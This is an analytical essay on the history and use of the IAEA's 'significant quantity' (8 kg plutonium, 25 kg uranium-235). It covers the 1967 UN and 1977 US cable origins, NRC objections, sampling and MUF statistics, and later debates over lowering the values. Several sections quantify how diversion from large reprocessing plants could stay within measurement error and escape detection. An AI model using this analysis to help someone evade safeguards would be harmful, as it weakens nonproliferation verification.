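Terrorists and established nuclear powers are missing from this picture for legal reasons. *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards*, which Stieff Research and Development wrote for a 1977 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that the IAEA's statute gave the agency no authority to police thieves or to stop a nuclear power from building more weapons.

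The IAEA said that the threshold amounts include material that a state would unavoidably lose while making a device. The UN experts do not mention losses where they give their two weights, but they counted 80 kg of plutonium for a programme of ten warheads. The 8 kg is therefore the amount a country would have to produce for each warhead, which must already include any losses. The report does not make clear whether the Swedish researchers allowed for losses, or how much they allowed.

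The IAEA also acknowledged in a footnote that the "highly sophisticated techniques" of nuclear-weapon states could significantly reduce the threshold amount, but it called these "special cases that need not be considered here". Critics later focused on this assumption because such techniques may spread.

Thomas Shea gave as a reason for the 8 kg that the state cannot test its weapon, but the 1967 report does not make this assumption. The UN experts included tests in their programmes, at $12 million for a single underground test and $15 million for four, yet they used the same weight as the IAEA. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because the Swedish estimate may have been for an untested design all along. But it suggests that officials kept an existing number and justified it by the adversary they cared about, without recalculating it.

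### How SAGSI put numbers on the safeguards aim

According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the INFCIRC/153 template left "timely" and "significant" undefined, and the task of defining them went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a group of technical experts that advises the IAEA.

SAGSI found that defining the aim of safeguards required four numbers: the size of the loss that inspectors should detect, the time they had to detect it, the probability that they would succeed, and the probability of a false alarm. The template does not mention false alarms, but a detection goal needs a limit on them. Without one, inspectors could catch almost every diversion by raising an alarm over every small discrepancy in a plant's books, but they would accuse many innocent governments.

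In 1977 SAGSI gave the IAEA's director of safeguards its numerical estimates. Cochran stresses that the group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and that the IAEA accepted them on those terms. The agency needed some way to set priorities because its inspectorate was small. Stieff Research and Development counted 43 inspectors in the operations division in March 1976, when the whole safeguards budget for the year was about $6.4 million.

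Cochran writes that SAGSI considered the problem for several years. That is hard to reconcile with a text from about the end of 1976, in which Stieff Research and Development described SAGSI as "recently established". The group probably did not have long to work on the numbers before recommending them.

SAGSI probably adopted weights for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that were already in circulation. In September 1994 Bruno Pellaud, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, confirmed in a letter to Cochran and Paine that the SQs came from analyses first done more than 25 years earlier. That dates the analyses to 1969 or before, well before SAGSI existed, and is consistent with the Swedish study of 1967. The 75 kg for low-enriched uranium is harder to explain this way, because the UN experts had given no figure for it.

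### The American cable of October 1977

*US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978), a paper that became public in 2025, shows what the US government wanted at the time. Two office directors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent it to their commissioners on 14 February 1978. It describes how officials drafted State Department cable 254712 of 23 October 1977, on how effective IAEA safeguards should be. The cable and NRC staff's comments on it are attached. James Shea of the NRC is not the Thomas Shea who worked for the IAEA.

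In 1977, officials from the State Department, the Department of Energy, the NRC and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) met informally to discuss numerical goals for safeguards. They wanted to advise Carl Bennett, the American member of SAGSI, and planned to send a cable before SAGSI's meeting on 28 September. ACDA, which was drafting the cable, missed that date. It circulated a revised version about a day after the meeting and received the NRC's comments around 4 October, but rejected several of the major ones.

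On 7 October NRC staff suggested that the government prepare a report to support the numbers, but the other agencies apparently thought there was no time. American officials were about to discuss European inspections with the IAEA and Euratom, the Western European nuclear organisation, and wanted a position on record first. The State Department sent the cable two days before the talks began, without the NRC's clearance. It went to embassies in nine Western European capitals, as well as Vienna and Tokyo.

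The cable came too late to influence the meeting, so it is good evidence of the American position but weak evidence of why SAGSI chose its values. Bennett may have argued for the same numbers in person, since the officials had been working on them for him, but Shea and Smith do not report that he did. The Americans may equally have picked up values that SAGSI was already discussing. Both could also have taken 8 kg and 25 kg from the UN report, which was then ten years old.

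Edwin Lyman wrote about the cable in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2025. CND Salisbury's *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk* (2025) reproduces the opening of his article, in which he calls the cable "an important piece of the puzzle" for researchers studying the "murky origins" of IAEA safeguards. That description is fair, provided one remembers that the cable comes from the American side. Historians would need SAGSI's own records or its members' recollections to find out why it settled on its numbers.

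### What the State Department proposed

In the cable, the State Department set out how much nuclear material could go missing in a country within a year before the IAEA should be expected to notice. The limits were 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg of uranium-233, 25 kg of uranium-235 in more highly enriched uranium, and 20 tonnes of thorium. For less enriched uranium, the limit was 75 kg of uranium-235, although 100 kg "would also be acceptable". In either case, the total weight of the uranium could not exceed 20 tonnes, the amount of depleted uranium that could be exempted from safeguards in a country.

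U.S. officials were willing to accept either 75 or 100 kg, which suggests that nobody in Washington had calculated this limit closely. The higher value is a third larger than the lower, and the State Department gave no reason to prefer the lower one.

The cable also differs from later IAEA practice on where to divide low-enriched from highly enriched uranium. The State Department wanted the line at 10 percent. Lawrence Hafstad had said in 1954 that uranium below that level was safe in any amount. The department was prepared to accept 20 percent, but it understood that the IAEA had practical problems in making distinctions at that level. The cable did not explain those problems. The department also opposed a separate category for uranium just above 10 percent, so its preferred rule would have counted that uranium as highly enriched.

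That choice would have greatly changed how the material now called HALEU is counted. A store of 300 kg at 19.75 percent, which is about 0.8 of an SQ under the IAEA's rule, would have counted as almost 2.4. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) summarised Lyman's article as showing an urgent need for an international review of small reactors that use such fuel. The cable supports the view that American officials did not regard 20 percent as the obvious place for the line. But they gave no technical argument for 10 percent, so the cable adds little evidence about what a state could do with uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent.

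The State Department proposed a stricter goal for single plants, where the IAEA should be able to detect the loss of the amounts above or of a tenth of the material that the plant held or processed in a year, whichever was smaller. At a plant that handled 50 kg of plutonium a year, inspectors would have had to detect a loss of 5 kg. The officials also suggested setting a lower limit so that inspectors would not waste effort on places with very little material.

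The IAEA was to have a 95 to 99 percent chance of detecting such a loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a year. For low-enriched uranium and thorium, a 90 percent chance was enough. The chance of wrongly concluding that a state had diverted material was to be between 1 and 5 percent.

The State Department also wanted to detect missing material much sooner than the annual accounts would allow. It wanted cameras, seals and inspectors to reveal the removal of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 within a week, or within two to three months if the material was still in irradiated fuel. Officials reasoned that the time allowed for detection should depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

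### The objections of the NRC staff

Shea and Smith told the commissioners that the proposed goals came mainly from ACDA and that "no formal study or analyses had been conducted" to arrive at them. Nobody had rigorously checked whether the goals were consistent with one another. Their statement carries weight because they had taken part in the discussions, but the NRC had lost several arguments over the draft, and its directors had some reason to stress its weaknesses. The statement applies to the American proposal, so it does not show that the Swedish researchers of 1967 or the members of SAGSI had done no analysis.

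The NRC staff thought that fixed amounts could help the IAEA decide how often to inspect, where to station inspectors permanently, and which countries to report to its Board of Governors. But they were not sure that these advantages outweighed the disadvantages.

The staff worried that people would treat the goals as permitted losses. A government or an inspector might conclude that a loss of less than 8 kg of plutonium did not matter, although a state could remove smaller amounts repeatedly. The staff insisted that the IAEA should not regard such losses as acceptable. They also feared that the wording of the rule for single plants might suggest that a plant with less than the stated amount needed no safeguards.

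Pellaud gave a partial answer in a 1994 letter. He pointed out that inspectors have some chance of detecting a loss of any size, including one smaller than an SQ. That is correct for a single loss, but there is still a danger that officials will stop asking questions once they find that a discrepancy is smaller than an SQ.

The staff also doubted whether the goals were attainable. Detection and false-alarm probabilities depend on how accurately a plant can measure its material, and the staff complained that some combinations within the State Department's ranges might be practical while others were "virtually impossible". If the errors in a plant's yearly plutonium balance are normally distributed, detecting a loss of 8 kg with 95 percent probability and a 5 percent false-alarm rate requires a standard error of no more than about 2.4 kg. The most demanding combination in the cable, 99 percent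 detection with 1 percent false alarms, requires a standard error of no more than about 1.7 kg.

This is very demanding for large plants that reprocess spent fuel. The NRC staff thought that the goal for plutonium might be impossible to meet in any country with a plant able to process 100 tonnes of fuel a year. Later figures from Cochran support their view. He puts the plutonium content of spent power-reactor fuel at about 1 percent, and the usual discrepancy between recorded and measured plutonium at a reprocessing plant at 0.5 to 1 percent of throughput. A plant processing 100 tonnes a year would therefore handle about 1,000 kg of plutonium, with an expected discrepancy of 5 to 10 kg. The staff added that a country with a nuclear industry as large as that of the United States would have difficulty meeting the goals nationwide.

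The State Department had anticipated part of this criticism. It argued that the goals should follow from the danger of proliferation, and that the IAEA should not relax them merely because it could not yet meet them. The gap between the goals and what inspectors could do would show how much more money and research safeguards needed. The NRC staff agreed that goals should be targets but wanted some idea of how the IAEA could reach them within a reasonable time. Otherwise, they warned, the goals might prove so impractical that they would discredit the idea of having any.

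Governments can use a target based only on the danger to see whether their inspectorate is too weak, but officials may report for decades that they have not met it. A target tailored to existing instruments is easier to meet, but meeting it gives less assurance that a state could not make a weapon unnoticed. Shea and Smith reported that the executive branch regarded the numbers as desirable goals that the IAEA could not yet achieve.

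The staff found the amounts for uranium inconsistent. A state could use highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 directly in an explosive, whereas it could not use less enriched uranium this way "in any quantity". Yet the limit for less enriched uranium was only three or four times higher. The staff concluded that either the limit for highly enriched uranium was too high or the limit for less enriched uranium was too low.

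This objection is based only on how ready the material is for use. A state might also enrich its uranium further, and then the amount of weapons material it would end up with matters. Cochran calculates that one SQ of uranium at 20 percent enrichment, counted at the 75 kg rate, would yield about three SQs of highly enriched uranium. By this measure, 75 kg is lenient for material near the top of the low-enriched range, whereas the staff thought it too strict. The disagreement comes from using one number for both the amount of material and the work a state still has to do with it.

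The NRC staff wanted the enrichment line at 20 percent. They noted that the State Department had mentioned practical problems with that value but had given no reason to depart from the line that the United States used in its domestic rules. The staff argued only for consistency with those rules and offered no technical argument. Their claim that uranium enriched below the line was unusable in any quantity is easier to defend with a line at 10 percent than at 20 percent, since Hafstad had thought that uranium between 10 and 20 percent needed a cap.

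They were only partly right to consider the separate rule for single plants unnecessary because the limit for a whole country was stricter. The country limit was stricter when a state took a little from each of several plants. But at any plant that handled less than 80 kg of plutonium a year, a tenth of the material would have been less than 8 kg, so the rule for single plants would have been stricter.

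The staff made a stronger case about surveillance. They questioned whether the IAEA could detect a removal within a week under its agreements with member states. The State Department also wanted assurance that no unreported material entered or left a plant, which would require inspectors to watch every building where the plant used or stored nuclear material. Governments would probably also have to fence off these areas and allow the IAEA to search everyone who passed through. The staff supported the aim but thought it impossible to achieve at the time.

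### The values in the IAEA's glossary

The NRC planned to send these comments to ACDA by the end of February 1978 and ask for an early discussion. Two years later, according to Lyman, the IAEA published the uranium SQs in its first safeguards glossary: 25 kg for uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, and 75 kg for uranium below 20 percent. The table compares the UN figures and the American proposal with the values in force by the 1987 edition, as Cochran and Paine list them.

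| Material | United Nations, 1967 | US cable, October 1977 | IAEA values, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg, at 95 percent plutonium-239 | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | No figure | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| More highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium at 90 to 95 percent | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Less enriched uranium | No figure | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 100 kg | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
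| Thorium | No figure | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Line between the two kinds of uranium | None | 10 percent preferred, 20 percent accepted | 20 percent |

The IAEA's weights are the same as those in the cable, and for less enriched uranium it uses the lower of the two American figures. Its enrichment line is the one the NRC staff had wanted and the State Department had been willing to accept. SAGSI offered its numbers as provisional guidelines, but Lyman notes that the IAEA still bases its inspection goals on the uranium values from the 1980 glossary.

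## How a significant quantity directs inspections

Inspectors at a nuclear plant have to decide how many containers to measure, how precisely to measure them and when to come back. The IAEA uses the SQ to set an inspection goal for each facility, with one part for quantity and one for timeliness.

The quantity part covers a material balance period, the time between the plant operator's successive measurements of everything on site, usually about a year. Under the IAEA's definition, inspectors must do enough over that period to conclude that the state has not diverted one SQ or more from the plant and that nobody has secretly produced or separated direct-use material there. The timeliness part concerns abrupt diversion, the removal of a whole SQ in a single action, which a yearly count may detect too late.

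### Checking a store of separate items

At a reactor or a storage site, the material sits in separate items such as fuel assemblies or sealed cans. The operator's books list every item, and inspectors count the items and measure a random sample. The SQ determines the size of the sample. Suppose a store holds N items of equal content, and a state would have to empty at least D of them to obtain one SQ. If inspectors accept a probability β of missing the diversion, the IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is

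n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up.

The more items a state has to empty, the more likely inspectors are to pick one of them, so the sample can be smaller. The IAEA commonly works with detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 percent, which it calls low, medium and high. In a store of 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, a state would have to empty four cans to get 8 kg, or one SQ. Inspectors would need to check 6 cans for a 20 percent chance of finding an empty one, 16 for a 50 percent chance and 44 for a 90 percent chance. If the SQ were 4 kg, they would need to check 69 cans for a 90 percent chance.

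The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a can that has been tampered with. An empty can is easy to recognise, but a state could instead take 80 grams from each of the 100 cans. Inspectors could then discover the theft from any can, but only with an instrument that can measure a 4 percent shortfall. They therefore split the sample, using quick checks on many items to find large shortfalls and slower, more precise measurements on a few to find small ones. The IAEA warns that the real chance of detection can be lower than the chosen level, because it also depends on how reliably each method identifies a defect.

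### How quickly inspectors should notice

For the timeliness part, the IAEA estimates the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a material into finished metal weapon components. The table lists these estimates alongside the timeliness goals that Cochran quotes from the previous edition of the IAEA's glossary.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
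| Plutonium, uranium-233 or HEU as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The estimates assume a state that already has every plant it needs, has practised the process on substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The SQ assumes a state making its first weapon, so together the two assumptions describe a beginner that has finished everything except the nuclear components. Assuming this much preparation makes the time estimates cautious, but it does not make the SQ smaller.

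The IAEA still uses these goals. In July 2025 it reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one SQ of HEU within a month and that the agency's check of Iran's stock was overdue (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

Cochran considers the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal reasonable, judging by American experience in 1945, but he finds the one-month detection goal puzzling. A state could finish its components weeks before inspectors were due to notice the missing metal. He also argues that even prompt detection would leave too little time, because IAEA staff would have to report to the Board of Governors, and the board to the UN Security Council, before anyone could pressure the government.

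The IAEA could answer the first objection by inspecting metal every week, at a much higher cost. More frequent inspections would not answer the second, because a state could still finish in ten days. Diplomats would have more time only if such material were kept out of the state or in a less usable form. Cochran adds that limited resources and resistance from member states keep the actual frequency of inspections below the goals. Monthly inspections can still deter diversion, even if they cannot guarantee a warning in time, because a government that wants to be under suspicion as briefly as possible risks inspectors arriving in the middle of its work.

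### Facilities that hold less than one SQ

A store with three 2 kg cans of plutonium holds 6 kg, less than the 8 kg SQ, so a state cannot divert an SQ from it at one time. The sampling formula does not apply, because a state would have to empty four cans to obtain an SQ. But comprehensive agreements cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, so the IAEA cannot ignore places that hold less than an SQ.

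Under the IAEA's definition, taking less than a significant quantity in a single action may also count as abrupt diversion if it removes a large fraction of the declared inventory. The IAEA does not fix that fraction, so inspectors must judge each case.

Small stores matter because a state can combine them. Two stores with 6 kg of plutonium each hold a total of one and a half SQs. A state could also borrow material from one facility to fill a gap at another while inspectors are there, a concealment method on the IAEA's list. A small reactor may contain little material yet be able to make more, for instance if its operator irradiates undeclared uranium. The quantity part of the inspection goal therefore also covers undeclared production.

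The IAEA has become more careful about relaxing its rules for states with very little nuclear material. In 1974 it introduced the small quantities protocol, which simplifies safeguards for states with minimal or no nuclear material and activities. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2005 the Board of Governors decided the original version was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text. The IAEA no longer draws safeguards conclusions for states that still have the original version.

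### Material unaccounted for

Counting items does not work in plants that handle nuclear material as powder, gas or solution, which the IAEA calls bulk handling facilities. Inspectors there compare the amount that the books say the plant should contain with the amount that the operator measures. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory

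Receipts here include all increases, such as production, and shipments include all decreases, such as waste. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg. If the operator finds only 108 kg, MUF is 2 kg. A negative MUF means the operator has measured more than the books show.

In a store of separate items, MUF should be zero, and any other result requires an investigation. In a bulk plant, MUF is almost never zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error and some material sticks to pipes and vessels. The standard deviation of MUF (σ) is how far measurement error alone typically moves it from zero. Analysts calculate σ by combining the errors of all the measurements in the balance.

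Random measurement errors partly cancel out when the operator repeats a measurement. Repetition doesn't reduce systematic errors, such as those from a scale that always reads slightly low. In a plant with a large throughput, a small systematic error can add up to many kilograms.

A state can exploit this by removing material and accurately reporting the resulting MUF, hoping inspectors will attribute it to measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. To test for it, inspectors need a threshold above which MUF triggers an alarm. The choice of threshold determines how often they accuse an innocent state and how often they fail to detect a diversion.

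If nothing is missing and the errors are normally distributed, MUF exceeds 1.645σ only 5 percent of the time. Setting the alarm at 1.645σ therefore gives a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Now suppose that a state has taken an amount M. The possible values of MUF still spread out by σ, but they centre on M and no longer on zero. For 95 percent of them to lie above the alarm level, M has to be another 1.645σ higher. The smallest loss that inspectors can detect with 95 percent probability is thus

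M = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ, or about 3.3 standard deviations.

A loss of 1.645σ, exactly at the alarm level, has only a 50 percent chance of setting off the alarm. Stricter limits on false alarms raise the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect. The IAEA gives 1 percent as a typical false-alarm probability, and at that rate a loss must be about 4σ to have a 95 percent chance of detection.

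### A large reprocessing plant

Plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel are the hardest case for inspectors because they handle large amounts of direct-use material in solution. Cochran gives the example of a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent power-reactor fuel a year, and notes that some commercial plants have ten times that capacity. The fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so the pilot plant handles about 800 kg of plutonium a year and the larger plants about 8,000 kg each.

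The IAEA publishes the measurement uncertainty it expects in the material balance of each kind of plant. The uncertainty is 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment and 0.3 percent for making uranium fuel. The figures in the table are calculated by applying the 1 percent to a year's throughput, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

| | 80 tonnes of fuel a year | 800 tonnes of fuel a year |
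|---|---|---|
| Plutonium processed | 800 kg | 8,000 kg |
| σ | 8 kg | 80 kg |
| Loss detectable with 95 percent probability | 26 kg, or 3.3 SQs | 263 kg, or about 33 SQs |
| Chance of detecting a loss of one SQ | 26 percent | 6 percent |

At the larger plant, a loss of 8 kg moves MUF by a tenth of a standard deviation. The chance of an alarm rises from 5 percent when nothing is missing to 6 percent when an SQ is missing, so the yearly balance provides almost no evidence of whether a state has taken enough for a weapon.

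The IAEA's 1 percent figure dates from the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. If its operator could close the balance to within 0.2 percent, the detectable loss would fall to 53 kg, still almost 7 SQs. Detecting one SQ with 95 percent probability would require an uncertainty of about 0.03 percent.

*Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reached a similar conclusion. It found that conventional accounting appeared unable to assure detection of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year at plants processing much more than about 100 tonnes of fuel. This estimate is more optimistic for small plants than the table's figures. Detecting 8 kg a year at a 100-tonne plant would require a measurement uncertainty of about 0.24 percent, so the estimate assumes measurements around four times better than the IAEA's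 standard. The report added that whether Japan's Tokai plant, with a capacity of about 90 tonnes, could meet the goal depended on the details of its accounting and its actual throughput.

Cochran goes further and argues that a state with a large declared plant could divert an SQ in about a month without detection. The figures above support him for a single SQ, but a state that kept diverting material to build a whole arsenal would run a growing risk of detection. Twelve such diversions in a year would total 96 kg, or 1.2σ, and inspectors would still have only about a one in three chance of an alarm from the yearly balance.

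### What cameras and faster accounting can add

Plant operators can close their balances more often, an approach called near-real-time accounting. They estimate the plutonium in tanks and pipes while the plant is running instead of waiting for the annual shutdown. Less material passes through the plant between two balances, so each balance has less measurement error that could conceal a theft.

The larger plant in the example processes about 154 kg of plutonium a week. If the error in each weekly balance were again 1 percent, σ would be about 1.5 kg, and a sudden loss of 8 kg would be more than five standard deviations. A 5 percent chance of a false alarm each week would mean two or three false alarms a year, so inspectors would have to set the alarm threshold higher than before. A threshold of about 3.1σ would keep the chance of any false alarm during the year to about 5 percent and still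 give inspectors a 98 percent chance of detecting the loss within the week.

This is a best case because it ignores the error in estimating how much plutonium is inside the equipment, which does not shrink when balances become more frequent. The method is also much weaker against a state that diverts plutonium slowly. Spread over a year, 8 kg is about 150 grams a week, a tenth of a standard deviation. Inspectors can add up the weekly results to look for a trend, but the systematic errors add up too. Near-real-time accounting is therefore much better suited to the timeliness part of the inspection goal than to the quantity part.

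Containment and surveillance work without measuring the amount of plutonium. Containment means walls, vessels and seals that make it hard to remove material unseen, while surveillance relies mainly on cameras. Inspectors also check the plant against its declared design, so they know where the pipes lead and which doors to watch. A state that wanted to hide the removal of plutonium within the 80 kg of uncertainty in the plant's accounts would still have to get it out past these measures.

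The IAEA concedes that in a plant with a very large inventory or throughput, it has a low chance of detecting diversion hidden in material unaccounted for (MUF). It claims to give only "credible assurances", not absolute ones, that states are keeping their commitments, and it bases its conclusions on a combination of measures. Its case is therefore that accounting is one of several safeguards, all of which a state would have to defeat.

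Cochran is not persuaded, and thinks a state could divert limited amounts from a declared reprocessing plant with little risk of detection unless someone informed on it. The Office of Technology Assessment took a position in between. Its analysts thought that accounting alone understated the value of safeguards, because the other measures rule out some ways of diverting material and make others less likely. But they found that contribution very difficult to quantify. In 1995 they wrote that the IAEA had not been able to demonstrate that it could safeguard a plant as large as the one Japan was building at Rokkasho, and had not considered that it might be unable to.

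The disagreement is largely about what counts as meeting a numerical goal. Nobody in this dispute denies that cameras and seals reduce the chance of a successful theft. But if no one can estimate by how much, the IAEA cannot show that it has a 90 or 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of one SQ at such a plant. It can reasonably say that diversion would be difficult and risky, but that is a weaker claim than its goal requires.

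### From facilities to whole states

Until the early 1990s, inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its inspected facilities. No sampling plan could have revealed uranium that Iraq had not declared. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that making sure a state had no hidden facilities was probably more important than making small improvements to safeguards at declared ones, but warned that diversion would become more attractive if those safeguards deteriorated badly.

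In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts such a protocol gives the agency more information and access to more places. If inspectors then find no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion", as it first did in 1999, that all nuclear material in the state has remained in peaceful activities. It can then accept longer detection times and inspect some of the state's facilities less intensively.

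Since 1995 inspectors have also used a method that does not depend on quantities, wiping surfaces in enrichment plants and analysing the particles they collect. Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, considered this a significant deterrent to secretly making HEU in a plant declared for low-enriched uranium, because some particles almost always escape. A single particle can reveal a forbidden enrichment level, though it does not show how much the plant has made. Miller noted that inspectors had no comparable way to detect a plant making more low-enriched uranium than it declared.

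In the early 2000s the IAEA began writing a separate plan, called a state-level approach, for each state. The agency's analysts map the acquisition paths, the technically plausible sequences of steps by which the state could obtain material for a weapon. One path might begin with declared spent fuel, continue with undeclared work at a declared reprocessing plant and end at a hidden workshop. The analysts then decide which steps inspectors should watch most closely.

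The IAEA takes six factors into account, all of which it describes as objective:

- the state's type of agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn about it;
- its nuclear industry and technical capabilities;
- the competence of its own accounting system;
- the agency's ability to use particular measures there, such as inspections at short notice;
- how well the state cooperates;
- the agency's past experience in the state.

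The IAEA says that path analysis involves no judgement about what a government intends.

The older Safeguards Criteria set the same inspection work for the same kind of plant everywhere, whereas a state-level approach bases its assumptions about the adversary on what each state can do. A country with a reprocessing plant has a short route from spent fuel to plutonium metal, while a country with only a research reactor would first have to build or buy several other things. Inspectors can therefore do more work in one country than in another that holds the same material.

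The IAEA kept the SQ through this change. It defines an acquisition path as a way to obtain one SQ of weapon-usable material in metallic form. It also gives inspectors a performance target for each step they watch, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given time. The agency varies the probability and the time from state to state, but not the SQ values of 8 kg and 25 kg. Where it has not written a state-level approach, it still relies mainly on the Safeguards Criteria.

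The agency also uses the SQ to add up different materials. It reported in *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) that it had state-level approaches for 130 states with comprehensive agreements, which held 97 percent of the material measured in SQs. A count by weight would look very different, because a tonne of natural uranium is 0.1 SQ and a tonne of plutonium is 125 SQs.

Totals in SQs can also mislead because they rise as reactors run, even if no state comes closer to separating any plutonium. A tonne of fresh reactor fuel at 4 percent enrichment contains 40 kg of uranium-235, or about half an SQ. After use, the same fuel contains roughly 10 kg of plutonium, which alone makes 1.25 SQs. The total is therefore a reasonable measure of how much material inspectors have to account for, but a poor measure of how close governments are to new weapons.

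### Safeguards in 2025

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025 and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an account of the agency's Safeguards Statement by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad. It drew conclusions for 179 of those states. The other 11 still had the original small quantities protocol. A year earlier, the agency had drawn conclusions for 175 states, after more verifications (over 3,000) at fewer locations (over 1,300).

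In 2025, 138 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For the other 63, it concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful activities, because it was still assessing whether they had anything undeclared. It reached the same limited conclusion for 32 states without an additional protocol. The European Union supported state-level approaches as a way to make safeguards more effective and efficient, but asked for more information about how the IAEA was developing them.

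Much of the agency's inspection work happens without an inspector measuring anything. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, but collected fewer than 1,000 samples.

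Stocks of separated plutonium, which a state could convert into weapon components in weeks, show how large the accounting task is. Governments' declarations add up to about 379 tonnes of civilian plutonium at the end of 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). About 146 tonnes were under IAEA or Euratom safeguards. At 8 kg per SQ, that is about 18,000 SQs, and inspectors are supposed to be able to detect the removal of any one of them within a month. The other 232 tonnes, about 29,000 SQs, were outside international safeguards.

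### A target, a trigger or a tolerated loss

People who cite the SQ may mean an amount that inspectors should be able to detect, an amount that determines how hard they work, or an amount that a state may lose without consequences. The IAEA's definitions fit the first meaning best, because the inspection goal concerns what inspectors can rule out. If inspectors do not meet that goal, the agency lacks grounds to conclude that nothing was diverted, but the state has not necessarily taken anything. In a June 2026 report to its board, the IAEA (2026) said it had warned Iran that it would not be able to rule out diversion without reports and access.

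Because the SQ is a target, it also determines inspection effort. In its 2025 report on Iran, the IAEA described timeliness goals as performance targets that set how often and how intensively inspectors should verify material. However, inspections can start below one SQ, and a state with thousands of SQs for which the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion may have fewer inspections per SQ than a state with only a few.

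The IAEA's definitions do not permit losses smaller than an SQ. The agency defines protracted diversion as the removal of small amounts that add up to an SQ over a material balance period, so inspectors have to consider each removal. But a state could take longer than one such period. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that however small a yearly loss inspectors can detect, a state can obtain the same total by taking less each year over more years, although delaying it has some value.

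In 1978, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission feared that people would treat the numbers as permitted losses. The way the IAEA reports its results makes that misunderstanding harder to notice. Inspectors who meet the quantity goal at a plant can rule out, with some probability, the diversion of one SQ or more. The agency then reports in its yearly statement that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states, without mentioning a minimum amount. It reaches this conclusion when it has found no indication to the contrary, but the accounts at a large reprocessing plant may not reveal a missing SQ.

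## The case that the quantities are too high, and the replies

In August 1994 Cochran and Paine asked the IAEA to cut its SQs for direct-use material to about an eighth of their values. The SQ for plutonium and uranium-233 would fall from 8 kg to 1 kg, and the SQ for uranium-235 in HEU from 25 kg to 3 kg. German authorities had recently broken up a smuggling deal that reportedly would have involved 4 kg of weapon-usable plutonium for $250 million. Four kilograms is half an SQ under the IAEA's values and four SQs under those Cochran and Paine proposed.

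They reasoned that the SQ should reflect what a capable state needs, because safeguards cover countries with advanced nuclear industries. Such a state, they argued, needs far less than 8 kg of plutonium. The necessary knowledge has spread well beyond the nuclear powers, so inspectors cannot assume that a state lacks it. And because a state can take material from several places, careful inspectors should try to detect losses smaller than the amount needed for one weapon. One can accept some of these steps and reject others, and critics objected to different ones.

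### Whose ability should count

The IAEA's standard defence of its values was that they concern the first nuclear explosive of a state without nuclear weapons. Cochran and Paine replied that many such states, such as Japan and Germany, are technically sophisticated. Japan would also be building a first weapon, but with far better laboratories and engineers than most countries have, so the fact that a weapon is a state's first is little evidence of the state's ability. Cochran and Paine have the better argument on this point, because if the IAEA must use one value for every state and does not want to miss a diversion by the most capable one, it has to choose a value that suits that state.

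Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012), in *Significant Quantities Rant*, found much of the case for lower values convincing, at least in some contexts, but defended the SQ as a reference point. They noted that China needs much less HEU for a bomb than a terrorist group settling for a crude device. Governments have agreed on the SQ, and anyone can use it without estimating a particular group's skill. This is a good reason to have a single agreed number, but it does not favour 8 kg over 4 kg, since a lower value would work just as well once governments had agreed on it.

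Their main complaint was that people misuse the existing figure. A White House blog post had described 400 kg of HEU removed from various countries as enough for 16 bombs, evidently by dividing by 25. But the 25 kg figure refers to the uranium-235 in HEU, and some of the HEU removed was only 30 or 40 percent enriched. At an average of 36 percent, the 400 kg would have contained 144 kg of uranium-235, or fewer than six SQs.

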